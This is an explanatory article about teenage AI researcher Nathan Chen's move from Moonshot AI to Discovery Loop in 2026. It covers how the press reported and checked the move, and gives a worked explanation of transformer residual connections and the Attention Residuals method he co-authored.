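# Nathan Chen's move from Moonshot AI to Discovery Loop

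## What happened, who was involved and the terms needed

Nathan Chen Guangyu, a 17-year-old artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, confirmed on 3 December 2026 that he had joined Discovery Loop, a US start-up that is building AI to carry out research. He had announced on 15 October that he was leaving Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi language models. An anonymous account identified Discovery Loop as his next employer on 20 October, but neither he nor the company would confirm it then. These dates come from *Kimi“天才少年”去向确认* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

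Chen is one of three joint first authors of *Attention Residuals*, a March 2026 paper. Moonshot AI later used the paper's method in Kimi K3, a model it released in July 2026. He is not the American figure skater Nathan Chen, who won Olympic gold in 2022.

### Moonshot AI and Discovery Loop

Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, started Moonshot AI in early 2023 and named it after Pink Floyd's album *The Dark Side of the Moon*. According to Caixin Global, the company focused at first on processing long texts. Its Kimi chatbot could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once in October 2023 and 2 million a few months later. By November 2024 the company claimed 36 million monthly users. In early 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made advances that turned investors' attention from user numbers back to the quality of the models. Moonshot AI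 cut its advertising, dropped a model named K1 and put its resources into K2.

K2 came out in July 2025 with a trillion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Later versions of K2 stayed at that size, including K2.6, released in April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations*, 2026). Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 performed worse overall than two US models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but better than the other models in the comparison.

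Eight days after Chen announced his departure, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further training, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). The further training raised the score from 44 to 55 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Moonshot's leading model therefore still uses the design that Chen helped to produce.

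Moonshot AI's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, three of China's largest technology companies, and the investment firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China (Gordon, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). The company raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Caixin Global puts a later valuation at $50 billion. Moonshot may next list in Hong Kong, where it has reportedly filed confidentially for an IPO, according to an early September article by TechNode (*Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*, 2026).

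Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, launched Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three other former Google researchers. In his announcement, reprinted by Jacobs of the investment firm Radical Ventures, Dean said the company's mission is to automate machine learning, science and engineering.

### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. A chatbot writes its answers by repeating that calculation, adding one token each time. A token is a small piece of text, often a whole word or part of one.

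Given the text "The river bank", the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. We'll assume here that each word is one token. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, and few of them have a clear meaning. This example uses only two, the first for "water" and the second for "money". "River" starts as (4, 0) and "the" as (0, 0). "Bank" starts as (2, 2) because the word alone could mean either kind of bank.

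The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which is one processing step. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two sublayers, attention and feed-forward.

Attention mixes information between tokens. For each token it forms a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on relevance and add up to one. Suppose that in the first layer "bank" gets a weight of one half on "river", one half on itself and nothing on "the". The average is half of (4, 0) plus half of (2, 2), which comes to (3, 1). (A real model first multiplies each list by parameters, a step that this example skips.)

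The model adds the new list to the old one instead of replacing it, so the list for "bank" is now (2, 2) + (3, 1) = (5, 3). Adding each sublayer's output to a running total in this way is called a residual connection. It keeps the original information available to later layers. It also makes deep models trainable, because corrections during training can travel back through the additions to the first layers without fading out.

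The feed-forward sublayer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's list by large tables of parameters and produces another list to add to the running total. If it produces (1, −2) for "bank", the total becomes (6, 1), and little of the money sense remains.

The second layer repeats the procedure with its own parameters. The same steps have already brought "river" to (10, 1). The weights for "bank" are also new, say a quarter on "river" and three quarters on "bank" itself, which gives an average of (7, 1). The feed-forward sublayer then adds (1, −1).

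| Step | Output added | Running total for "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (2, 2) |
| Layer 1, attention | (3, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Layer 1, feed-forward | (1, −2) | (6, 1) |
| Layer 2, attention | (7, 1) | (13, 2) |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | (1, −1) | (14, 1) |

After the last layer, the model compares the final total with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and turns the match scores into probabilities. When the total is (14, 1), "flooded" is a likely next word and "lent" is an unlikely one.

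The final total in the table is the sum of five lists, each counted once. In the ordinary design, a later sublayer cannot take more of one earlier output and less of another. Attention Residuals, the method in the paper Chen co-wrote, replaces that sum with a weighted average whose weights the model learns.

### Training, compute and open weights

All the multiplications above depend on parameters, which start as random numbers and are then adjusted during training. The model receives some existing text, say "The river bank flooded", and calculates probabilities for each next token. If it gave "flooded" a probability of only 2 per cent, the training program calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and moves each one very slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. A large model is trained on trillions of tokens this way.

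Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or about 17 trillion operations per token if every token used all 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters. Mixture of experts is the standard way to reduce this. The designer splits the feed-forward sublayer into many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a small calculation called the router scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and K3 uses 16 of 896. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, the model has 104 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one token. That is less than 4 per cent of the total and reduces training to roughly 620 billion operations per token.

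These operations run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one such calculation, such as the attention average. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, because a GPU often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. In the example above, a simple kernel would compute the list (3, 1) and write it to memory, and a second kernel would fetch it to add it to (2, 2). A better kernel does both steps while the numbers are still on the chip, so the chip does the same amount of arithmetic but finishes sooner. At Moonshot AI, Chen worked on both kinds of saving, through model design and through kernels.

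After training, a model's parameters, also called weights, are stored in a file, and the developer decides who gets it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the files for their leading models private and sell access to the models. Moonshot AI publishes its own, so Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) on the day it came out. That is little more than half a byte per parameter, but still far too much for an ordinary computer to hold in memory, so companies that want to run such a model usually rent the chips.

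### Why a fifth less compute matters to Moonshot AI

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Gordon, Chinese developers responded by looking for ways to get more out of each unit of computing. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot AI's president, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." She said this pushed the company towards fundamental research and efficiency.

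*Attention Residuals* reported reaching the same quality with roughly a fifth less compute. Suppose a company plans a training run that would occupy all of its 10,000 chips for 100 days. With a fifth less compute, the run takes 80 days, and the chips are free for 20 days of other experiments. The company could also keep to 100 days and train a better model that would previously have needed 12,500 chips (10,000 divided by 0.8). A US competitor can pay for the extra 2,500 chips, but a Chinese company may not be able to buy them at all, so the method is worth more to it than the price of the chips would suggest.

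Savings like this can compound. Moonshot AI says that K3's new design, together with better training methods and data, made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Four independent improvements of 1.25 times each would multiply to about 2.4. By that estimate, Attention Residuals would account for about a quarter of the gain, but improvements measured separately do not always multiply exactly when researchers combine them in one model.

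Zhang is president of the company she was describing, and her remark needs some qualification. Moonshot AI did scale up from K2 to K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters. The export controls also don't cut it off from foreign chips altogether, since it describes testing kernels on Nvidia's H200, a US-designed processor, and on another vendor's chip. The important word in her remark is probably "simply". The company could add some compute each year, but it could not count on outspending its American rivals, so better methods had to make up part of the difference.

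Developers can also build a strong model more cheaply without changing its architecture, for example through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. Gordon reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI and four other Chinese developers of illicitly distilling its models. If the accusation is right, some of what Kimi models can do came from Anthropic's spending on compute, and K3's benchmark scores alone cannot show how much Moonshot AI owes to methods like Chen's.

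## How the move was reported and then confirmed

### 15 and 16 October: the mistaken Anthropic report

Chen announced his departure on X on 15 October 2026. According to *17岁天才少年，离职了* (China Newsweek 中国新闻周刊, 2026), he called his year at Kimi the best time of his life, thanked the company for giving him a chance when he was only 16, and wrote that there was more to explore. He did not name a new employer.

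Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who works on scaling up reinforcement learning, replied to the post. He asked whether Chen still planned to go to Carnegie Mellon University, invited him to San Francisco and suggested that he work at Anthropic. Chen thanked him and said he was just heading to the Bay Area.

At 22:01 that evening the Chinese technology site DoNews published an article by Yang Liang (杨亮), *月暗之面天才少年陈广宇刚离职，就被Anthropic挖角* (2026), roughly "Moonshot AI's young genius Chen Guangyu has only just left, and Anthropic has already poached him". The headline has two characters of Moonshot AI's Chinese name in the wrong order, which suggests haste. DoNews's summary for search engines added that Chen would go to the Bay Area to join Anthropic.

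The article contains no evidence for this. Yang Liang connects Chen with Anthropic only by describing Douglas's invitation and Chen's polite answer. The invitation was not a job offer, and Chen had not accepted anything. Chen's mention of the Bay Area did little to identify his next employer, since OpenAI, Google and a large share of American AI start-ups are also there.

Douglas may also have been inviting Chen to consider several companies, including Anthropic. He mentioned "Prime" and "Base10", which China Newsweek took for teams inside Anthropic. Prime is more likely to be Prime Intellect, a separate AI company. *Thần đồng AI 17 tuổi bất ngờ rời công ty Trung Quốc* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, lists it with Anthropic among the companies that congratulated Chen and invited him to the Bay Area. Base10 may be Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses.

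Yang Liang again presents a guess as fact. On 11 October Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, wrote about an unnamed 17-year-old with job offers from several San Francisco AI companies. Yang Liang reports that readers inferred from Chen's LinkedIn page and from Douglas's reply that Das meant Chen. In the next paragraph, Yang Liang describes Das putting a question to Chen by name, but cites no confirmation from either of them that Chen was the 17-year-old.

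Meanwhile, according to China Newsweek, the Anthropic rumour became more specific, with people claiming that Chen might join the Claude team and work on scaling reinforcement learning. That is Douglas's speciality, so somebody had probably just attached his job description to Chen, though the detail made the rumour sound like inside information.

On 16 October, someone asked Chen under the post whether he was joining Anthropic, and he said no. An accurate headline the evening before would have been that an Anthropic researcher had publicly invited him, as anyone could have checked in the replies.

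### 20 October: an anonymous account names Discovery Loop

Arfur Grok, an anonymous X account that follows AI researchers' moves between American companies, linked Chen to Discovery Loop on 20 October. News sites in China and Vietnam repeated the claim the next day but described it differently. VnExpress' *Thần đồng AI Trung Quốc được cho là gia nhập startup* (2026) reported that Chen was going to join the company. 鞭牛士Bianews' *离职Kimi后，陈广宇被曝加入美国AI初创公司* (2026) has "reportedly joins" in the headline and "plans to join" in the text. Guancha wrote in December that the October claim was that he had already joined.

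The difference matters because people change their plans. "Plans to join" could have been true on 20 October even if Chen had later gone elsewhere, while "has joined" would mean he had already made his choice.

VnExpress seems to have reconsidered the wording of its headline. It published *Thần đồng AI Trung Quốc 'đã gia nhập' startup* (2026) shortly after noon on 21 October, Hanoi time, with the words for "has joined" in quotation marks. About two hours later, the headline had changed to "reportedly joins". The sentence below it had been cautious from the start.

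These outlets all repeated one post and had no other source, so their coverage added no evidence to it. Neither VnExpress nor Bianews reported what the post was based on.

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, tried to confirm the move. According to VnExpress, Chen gave the newspaper no comment, and a Discovery Loop representative declined to discuss personnel matters. Guancha also messaged Chen at the time and got no reply.

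### How far the account's record justified trusting it

The claim came with no visible evidence, so the case for believing it rested on the accuracy of the account's earlier posts. The best support came from the US news site Axios, where Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported on 24 August that Metz, a well-known researcher, had left OpenAI for Meta's AI laboratory. She noted that Arfur Grok had posted about the hire and that the account "has accurately highlighted a number of recent AI moves". A source familiar with the matter had confirmed the hire to Axios, so she did not rely on the account for the story.

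So Axios checked at least one of the account's calls. Fried did not list the others, give their number or mention any mistakes.

VnExpress credits Axios with a second example, Andrew Tulloch's move from Meta to Anthropic in September. VnExpress must have taken this from a later report, since Fried's article appeared in August. The example is also weaker than Metz. Albergotti (2026) broke the news of Tulloch's departure in Semafor's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* on 9 September. The Wall Street Journal named Anthropic as his destination the next day, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, and neither company had confirmed the move at that point.

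VnExpress gives no date for Arfur Grok's post about Tulloch. The post suggests that the account has good sources only if it came before the Journal's article. Otherwise, the account was just repeating what the newspaper had printed, and the post is almost no help in judging whether to believe the account's next exclusive.

There is still a decent argument for taking the account seriously, because naming the right employer is harder than answering a yes-or-no question. If Metz and Tulloch could each plausibly have gone to any of ten companies, someone guessing at random would get both right only once in a hundred tries. People in the industry guess better than that because they hear gossip and know who is hiring, but a series of early, correct predictions would be hard to explain without inside sources.

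Nobody seems to have counted the account's wrong claims. Journalists mention an account like this when it has been right about the story they are writing. They have little reason to write about a hire that never happened, and the owner of an anonymous account can delete a wrong claim with little damage to anyone's reputation.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a success rate from a few trials, makes it possible to see how much the missing errors matter. The rule puts the chance that the next call is right at

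(correct calls + 1) / (all calls + 2),

on the assumption that every success rate was equally likely at the outset. Two correct calls out of two give 3/4. If the account had also made five wrong calls that no journalist wrote about, the same two successes would give 3/9, or one in three. Fried's phrase "a number of recent AI moves" suggests more than two successes, which would raise both figures, but the second still depends on an unknown number of failures.

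On 21 October it was reasonable to think that Chen was probably going to Discovery Loop, but no outlet had found its own source for the move, so it could not yet be reported as fact. A post from an account with a good record is a lead to be confirmed, as Fried did with the Metz hire by finding her own source.

VnExpress also reported the opinion that the move was no surprise, because Discovery Loop was attracting AI researchers from around the world. This adds little, since the same could be said of Anthropic, which had been wrongly named as Chen's destination five days earlier.

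### Why the refusals to comment did not help

Discovery Loop's representative declined to discuss personnel matters in general. A company with that policy gives the same answer whether a rumour is true or false, so the refusal is not evidence that Chen had moved there.

For example, if 70 of 100 rumours about hires are true, and companies decline to comment on nine in ten, whether true or false, they will decline on 63 true rumours and 27 false ones. So 70 per cent of the rumours they decline to comment on are true, the same share as among all 100.

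Chen's silence was perhaps weak evidence that the Discovery Loop rumour was true, but it was not enough to confirm it. He had denied the Anthropic rumour within a day, so one might expect him to deny another false rumour just as quickly. But a single denial does not establish a pattern. He may also have realised that if he denied each false rumour, his first silence would reveal the true one, and stopped answering for that reason. He would also have had good reason to keep quiet if he was still choosing between employers.

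### 3 December: Chen confirms the move

Seven weeks after he left Moonshot AI, Chen posted that he had joined Discovery Loop. Guancha reported the post on 5 December, and Kuaikeji (快科技) followed a day later in *17岁Kimi天才少年转投新东家* (2026). Chen wrote that he enjoyed working and solving problems with his new colleagues. He added that being at a company at such an early stage was fun and more of a challenge than he had expected.

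Dean had announced the company's $1.2 billion funding round the day before. Neither outlet explains the timing. The company may have wanted to keep quiet about new staff until it had secured the funding, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

Both reports rely on Chen's post, and neither quotes Discovery Loop about him. Guancha describes him as one of the youngest people in a team of 43 but does not attribute this to the company. The lack of a company statement is not a serious gap, because Chen knows where he works, he wrote under his own name, and his employer could have contradicted him at once if he had made it up. His post is far better evidence than an anonymous one, even one that turned out to be right.

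Of the two claims about Chen's next employer, readers were less able to check the one that proved correct. Anyone could read Douglas's exchange with Chen and see that it did not support the Anthropic headline, but outsiders could not examine the basis for Arfur Grok's claim. The account has now been right once more, and this time it clearly posted before the confirmation, by more than six weeks. How often it has been wrong is still unknown, as it was in October.

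### What is still unreported

No outlet has reported when Chen started at Discovery Loop. He must have been working there before 3 December, since he could already compare the job with what he had expected. But he could have started before or after 20 October, so it is impossible to say whether "has joined" or "plans to join" was the right wording on that date.

His role is also unknown. Guancha points out that researchers can usually measure improvements in model design or GPU kernels with a number, and that Chen's experience of such work would be useful to a company trying to automate research. That is a sensible guess about why Discovery Loop would want him.

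No one has reported Chen's pay either. Das described offers to a teenager he did not name. Even if that teenager was Chen, nothing connects those offers with the terms he accepted.

Chen's reasons for leaving are only partly known. In his farewell post, he wrote warmly about Moonshot AI, made no complaints, and said only that he wanted to explore more. VnExpress, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the news surprised many people in the industry because he had been there for less than a year and was leaving before the company's Hong Kong listing. Employees who leave before a listing sometimes give up shares that would have become valuable, but no outlet has reported whether Chen had any.

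The closest thing to a further explanation is Das's account, relayed by Yang Liang, that Chen said San Francisco had a different atmosphere and that everyone there wanted to do the same things he did. If Chen did say this, it helps explain why he went to the Bay Area, but not why he chose Discovery Loop over the other companies there.

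## Chen's route to Moonshot AI and his share of its work

Nathan Chen joined Moonshot AI in November 2025, when he was 16 and in his last year of school. He had no degree, but specialists had read his technical writing online and he had spent seven weeks at an American start-up.

### From a hackathon to an internship

In early 2025 Chen took part in a hackathon for school students. Guancha reports that one of the judges, Dong Kehan, sparked his interest in large AI models. Yang Liang dates the event to February and names Moonshot AI as the organiser. If that is right, the company may have known of Chen nine months before it hired him. But Yang Liang may have confused Moonshot AI with Moonshot Academy, a Beijing school that has run similar hackathons, according to China Newsweek. The two names look alike only in English, so the mistake would have to come from an English text.

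By March, Chen was uploading research papers every day to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he called "sensei Gemini" on his blog, and asking it many questions. Li (2026) reported in *Meet 17-year-old Nathan Chen, co-author of Kimi's 'impressive' work* that Yuan Jingyang, a researcher at DeepSeek, also guided him while he studied classic papers and followed open-source projects. China Newsweek's profile, written seven months later, leaves Yuan out, which makes Chen look more self-taught than he was.

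In May 2025 Chen published a blog post about DeltaNet, a form of attention with a fixed-size memory. Songlin Yang, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied. Songlin Yang was especially well placed to judge the post, as first author of *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, a paper on how to train DeltaNet efficiently. An expert can check a technical argument without knowing the writer's age or school, so a good post can serve, in part, as evidence of ability in place of a degree.

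The reply brought Chen more readers, including the chief executive of Tilde Research, an AI start-up in Palo Alto, who asked him for a call. A columnist who writes as Shang Ye (熵野) reports in *Kimi少了一个天才少年* (2026), roughly "Kimi has lost a young genius", that Chen did not apply for a job straight away but kept reading and programming until he could write his own GPU kernels and use them in training. Li adds that he had to pass a timed test to get the internship.

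Chen started at Tilde in July and stayed for seven weeks. He later recalled spending 15 hours a day in the office, where he and other researchers worked on MoMoE, software that reduces the memory needed for mixture-of-experts models. After the summer, Moonshot AI made him an offer.

No outlet explains how Moonshot AI found Chen, but Yu Zhang, who became his closest collaborator there, is a likely connection. Zhang had written the DeltaNet paper with Songlin Yang. He is also the main maintainer of Flash Linear Attention, an open-source project that Yang started, according to a notice for a Tsinghua University talk, *Seminar #89* (2026). Chen's post was therefore about a subject Zhang knew extremely well, and Zhang could easily have come across it. It is unknown whether he recommended Chen.

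VnExpress also mentions that Chen received a fellowship from Rise, a talent programme for 15- to 17-year-olds funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. Nobody has linked the fellowship to either job.

### When he started and what he already knew

Journalists disagree about when Chen took up machine learning. Yang Liang says 2024, and Guancha says he started with large models at the 2025 hackathon. China Newsweek gives both 2024 and March 2025 in consecutive paragraphs, using the same Chinese phrase for first coming into contact with the subject.

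Shang Ye's column may explain the confusion. In April 2024, during his first year of senior high school, Chen decided to stop doing things he disliked. He later wrote that he only wanted to study computing and AI at the time. He may have begun with the basics that spring and moved on to research papers a year later. That would also fit Li's remark that Chen had engaged deeply with AI research only in the year before March 2026.

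How surprising the story is depends on the start date. Starting in April 2024 left 13 months to prepare for the DeltaNet post, while starting in March 2025 left only two. Two months is hard to believe for somebody with no background, because the subject requires linear algebra, programming and a good understanding of ordinary attention. The earlier start is more plausible, though 13 months is still very fast.

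Sources also disagree about his programming background. Yang Liang credits him with a solid grounding in competitive programming, in which contestants solve algorithmic puzzles against the clock. Shang Ye writes that Chen had no olympiad gold medal and had not coded since childhood. Both could be right, since many teenagers train for contests for a year or two and never win gold, but neither writer gives a source. The difference matters because contest practice would have helped Chen with a timed test and made his progress to GPU kernels a smaller step.

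### At Moonshot AI and Carnegie Mellon

Li and Shang Ye both report that Chen joined Moonshot AI as an intern. Yang Liang calls him a machine learning researcher, and the Tsinghua notice of April 2026 listed him and Zhang as researchers in the company's Scaling Team. Such notices describe speakers' work and do not establish their contractual titles. Chen most likely arrived as an intern and did a researcher's work, but it is unclear whether the company ever changed his title.

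One of his first tasks was to speed up the kernels for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot AI's relative of DeltaNet. His blog post had prepared him well for this. In his farewell post he recalled that he and Zhang had optimised the kernels and tried every design they could. Guancha reports that he also worked on training optimisers, the procedures that set how far each parameter moves after an error, but gives no details.

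Moonshot AI also let him test ideas on large models, which he could hardly have done on his own. In January 2026 he wrote on social media that he and Zhang were working on an exciting change to model architecture. *Attention Residuals* came out on 16 March, about four months after he joined.

Chen finished school in 2026. His LinkedIn profile, as Yang Liang describes it, shows him at Carnegie Mellon University from August to September of that year. The profile gives only months, so he could have been there from a few days to two months. The unnamed 17-year-old in Deedy Das's post left university after two weeks, but nobody has confirmed that this was Chen.

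Chen announced on 15 October that he had recently left Moonshot AI, but he did not say exactly when. He may have kept working for the company during the term, or he may have left in the summer and waited to tell people. His work before Carnegie Mellon had already made him employable.

### Who did what on Attention Residuals

*Attention Residuals* has 36 named authors. (An online listing has 37 because it includes "Kimi Team".) According to an appendix, the names are ordered by the significance of each person's contribution, except that project leaders come last. Chen is first, followed by Zhang and Jianlin Su, and an asterisk marks the three as equal contributors.

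Li reported that Chen's place at the top of the author list immediately caught the public's attention. If the first three authors contributed equally, Chen could have been listed third without any change in meaning. His place among the top three is more significant, since it puts his contribution above those of most of the 33 other authors, many of them presumably much more experienced.

The best evidence about the division of work is *Attention Residuals Memoirs* (Su, 2026), a blog post published three days after the paper. Su was already well known for RoPE, a widely used way of giving language models information about token order. He recounts that he wanted to replace the plain sum of earlier outputs with a weighted average, and chose a very simple way of setting the weights so he could try something quickly. His first tests showed a clear improvement.

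Chen and Zhang joined after Su shared his early results with the group, offering to help test the method on larger models. The team tried more complicated versions, most of which did worse. They kept one addition, a step that puts the earlier outputs on a common scale before the model compares them.

Then the engineers had to decide whether Moonshot AI had the resources to use the method in its largest models. One colleague worked out that running such a model would be feasible, partly because Su had chosen a simple design for convenience. But the training engineers concluded that their systems could not handle the extra memory and communication, and Su wrote that "we are poor."

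The team first tried letting each layer draw only on a limited window of other layers, but this performed worse than ordinary residual connections. Su credits Zhang and Chen with the solution, Block Attention Residuals, which groups the layers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block and takes the weighted average over those sums. This kept most of the benefit with little overhead, and the training and inference teams agreed to adopt it.

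The original idea was Su's, but Chen and Zhang share credit for a large contribution, the version that was practical for the company to use. Su admits that attention between layers was not new in 2026, and that the team found much of the earlier research only when it was preparing the paper. He argues that the achievement was making it efficient enough for a very large model, which is the problem Chen and Zhang's design addressed.

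Su's account is credible because he had little to gain from crediting two colleagues with rescuing his idea, and he wrote it seven months before Chen's departure became news. But he is only one participant, describing a project he started. Shang Ye gives the same division of work but also repeats Su's remark about being poor, so the column probably relies on Su's post and does not confirm it independently.

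But Su always names Zhang and Chen together, and does not say which of them first thought of using blocks, or who wrote the code and ran the experiments. The paper states that they contributed equally, which is evidence that Chen did more than assist Zhang, even though Zhang was an established specialist in efficient attention and Chen was a newcomer. The Tsinghua notice calls them "two of the main authors" and lists them as giving the talk together, but it doesn't specify their individual shares either.

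### Was Chen "behind" Kimi K3?

VnExpress introduced Chen as the researcher behind the success of Kimi K3, but later in the same article it said only that he contributed significantly to several of Moonshot AI's core innovations. Guancha calls Attention Residuals one of K3's core architectural techniques, and the evidence supports little beyond that.

On the rough estimate given earlier, Attention Residuals would account for only about a quarter of K3's gain in efficiency over K2, and Chen shares the credit for that quarter with 35 other people. K3 also has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the paper's main test model, which had 48 billion. Chen's place on the paper does not show how much he did to build and train a model that size.

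Su had the idea and encouraging results before Chen got involved, and Zhang was working on the same problem. Moonshot AI would probably have developed some form of Attention Residuals without Chen, though perhaps later or with a less efficient design. The same is true of most team research, and it doesn't diminish what Chen did. But it makes "behind the success of K3" a poor description of someone who jointly led the work on one of its techniques.

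Chen himself objected to this kind of coverage. He told interviewers "不要造神", literally "don't create gods", and asked people to look at the team's research and the problem it was trying to solve. Yang Liang reports that he also said everyone on the Kimi team had contributed to the paper. Su's account and the long list of authors support this claim, which might otherwise be discounted as polite modesty. Elon Musk's much-quoted praise, "Impressive work from Kimi", did not mention Chen.

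His colleagues seem to have valued him highly. Yulun Du, another author of the paper, wrote that he had several long talks with Chen about the decision to leave and found it sad and heartbreaking to see him go, but that exploring as much as possible might be the best choice at Chen's age. Farewell messages tend to be generous, and Du did not describe any particular piece of Chen's work. Still, a company doesn't usually hold several long talks with an intern about leaving unless it wants him to stay.

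## Attention Residuals: how the method works and how well it has held up

Moonshot AI reported that a model with Attention Residuals matches the quality of one with a plain sum while using about a fifth less compute. Several other groups have since also found gains, but two have reported that the method made their models worse in some tests.

### Why a plain sum becomes a problem

In the "river bank" example, each sublayer added its output to a running total. Write v₀ for the token's starting list of numbers and v₁, v₂ and so on for the outputs of the sublayers. After n sublayers, the next one receives

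x = v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

The model adds every output to the total at full weight, so the total keeps growing as the model gets deeper. A large total isn't a problem in itself, because each sublayer rescales it to a standard size before using it. But any single output makes up a smaller share of the total as more are added. If all the outputs had the same size and direction, the tenth would be about a tenth of the total when the model added it, and the fiftieth about a fiftieth.

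A late sublayer therefore needs an unusually large output to have much influence, and training pushes it to produce one. When Moonshot AI's researchers trained an ordinary model with 48 billion parameters, the outputs grew steadily with depth, and the earliest layers received much larger corrections than the rest. Later layers also cannot recover an individual early output from the sum. *Attention Residuals* cites earlier findings that engineers could remove a significant fraction of a trained model's layers with little loss, which suggests that many contribute little.

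Language models had a similar problem before the transformer. Recurrent networks, the main design at the time, compressed all earlier text into one running state. Attention solved this by giving the model direct access to each earlier token. Moonshot AI's researchers applied the same solution to layers.

### From a sum to a weighted average

With Attention Residuals, the next sublayer receives

x = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

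where the weights a₀ to aₙ are positive and add up to one. Each sublayer has its own query q, a list of parameters as long as the outputs themselves. The model uses it to calculate the weights in three steps:

1. It rescales each earlier output to a standard size, norm(vᵢ), so that an output does not get a high score just for being large. These rescaled copies are called keys.
2. It multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. This gives the score sᵢ = q · norm(vᵢ).
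3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₀) + … + exp(sₙ)).

After the first layer, the token "bank" has three earlier outputs (counting the starting list as one), which are (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, −2). If the query is zero, every score is 0 and every weight is 1/3, so the average is (2, 1/3). If training then changes the query so that the scores are 0, ln 2 and ln 4, their exponentials are 1, 2 and 4. These add up to 7, so the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The average is now about (1.71, −0.57), and the latest output counts four times as much as the starting list.

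The query is the same for every token, but the weights vary because the keys depend on the text. A sublayer can therefore draw on different layers for "river" and "bank".

Moonshot AI starts all the queries at zero, which its researchers found was necessary to keep early training stable. Zero queries give every output equal weight. In the example, the equal-weight average is (2, 1/3), and the plain sum of the three outputs is three times that, (6, 1). The factor of three makes no difference because each sublayer rescales its input. A model whose queries are all zero therefore makes the same predictions as an ordinary one, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training can then make the weights unequal wherever that reduces the error.

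### How the block version keeps the cost down

In small training runs, the full method needs almost no extra memory, because the training program already keeps every output to calculate the corrections. Developers of very large models save memory by discarding most outputs and recalculating them later. They also split the layers among groups of chips, each of which passes its result to the next. With the full method, the chips would have to keep every output and pass them all from group to group. *Depth Memory* (2026) points out that running the finished model also takes extra memory, since later layers need the earlier outputs.

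Block Attention Residuals reduce the number of lists to keep. The model handles each block of consecutive sublayers like this:

1. It adds up the outputs within the block, starting from zero.
2. When the block is finished, it stores the sum and starts a new one.
3. The input to each sublayer is a weighted average of the token's starting list, the stored sums and the unfinished sum of the current block.

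If each layer in the two-layer "bank" example is a block, the first block's sum is (3, 1) + (1, −2) = (4, −1). This example keeps the old outputs for simplicity, though new weights would change them in practice. The last feed-forward sublayer then draws on three lists: the starting list (2, 2), the stored sum (4, −1) and the unfinished sum (7, 1). It can no longer take more of (3, 1) and less of (1, −2), because the model has already added them together.

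In a model with 128 sublayers and eight blocks, the chips store eight sums and the starting list instead of all 128 outputs. Two other techniques reduce the overhead of using them.

The first is caching during training. Each group of chips often holds a few layers from different depths of a large model, so data passes through each group several times. Each group keeps the block sums it received on earlier passes, so the others need to send it only the new ones. According to the formula in *Attention Residuals*, this cuts the data sent by about a fifth with four groups and two passes, and by more than half with eight groups and four passes.

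The second is a two-phase calculation for running the model. Because the queries are fixed after training, the chip can process the stored sums for all 16 sublayers in a block together, reading them from memory once per block instead of once per sublayer. Each sublayer then adds the unfinished sum when it runs.

This gives exactly the same answer as a single calculation. In the example with scores of 0, ln 2 and ln 4, suppose the first two lists are already stored. The chip calculates v₀ + 2v₁ and records a total weight of 3. When the third list is ready, it adds 4v₂ to the sum and 4 to the total weight, then divides the sum by 7, which again gives weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

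For the 128-sublayer model, the researchers counted how many lists the chip reads or writes per sublayer to combine the outputs. The count was 3 for the plain sum, 5.5 for the block version, 24 for the full version and 34 for manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), a rival method from DeepSeek that keeps several running totals and learns how to mix them.

Long prompts still need a lot of memory because the chips store the block sums for every token. With eight blocks, a prompt of 128,000 tokens needs 15 gigabytes. Splitting the prompt among the chips reduces this to about 1.9 gigabytes per chip, and processing it in pieces as well reduces it to less than 0.3. Overall, Moonshot AI measured a slowdown of less than 4 per cent in training and less than 2 per cent in answering.

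### Where the 1.25-times figure comes from

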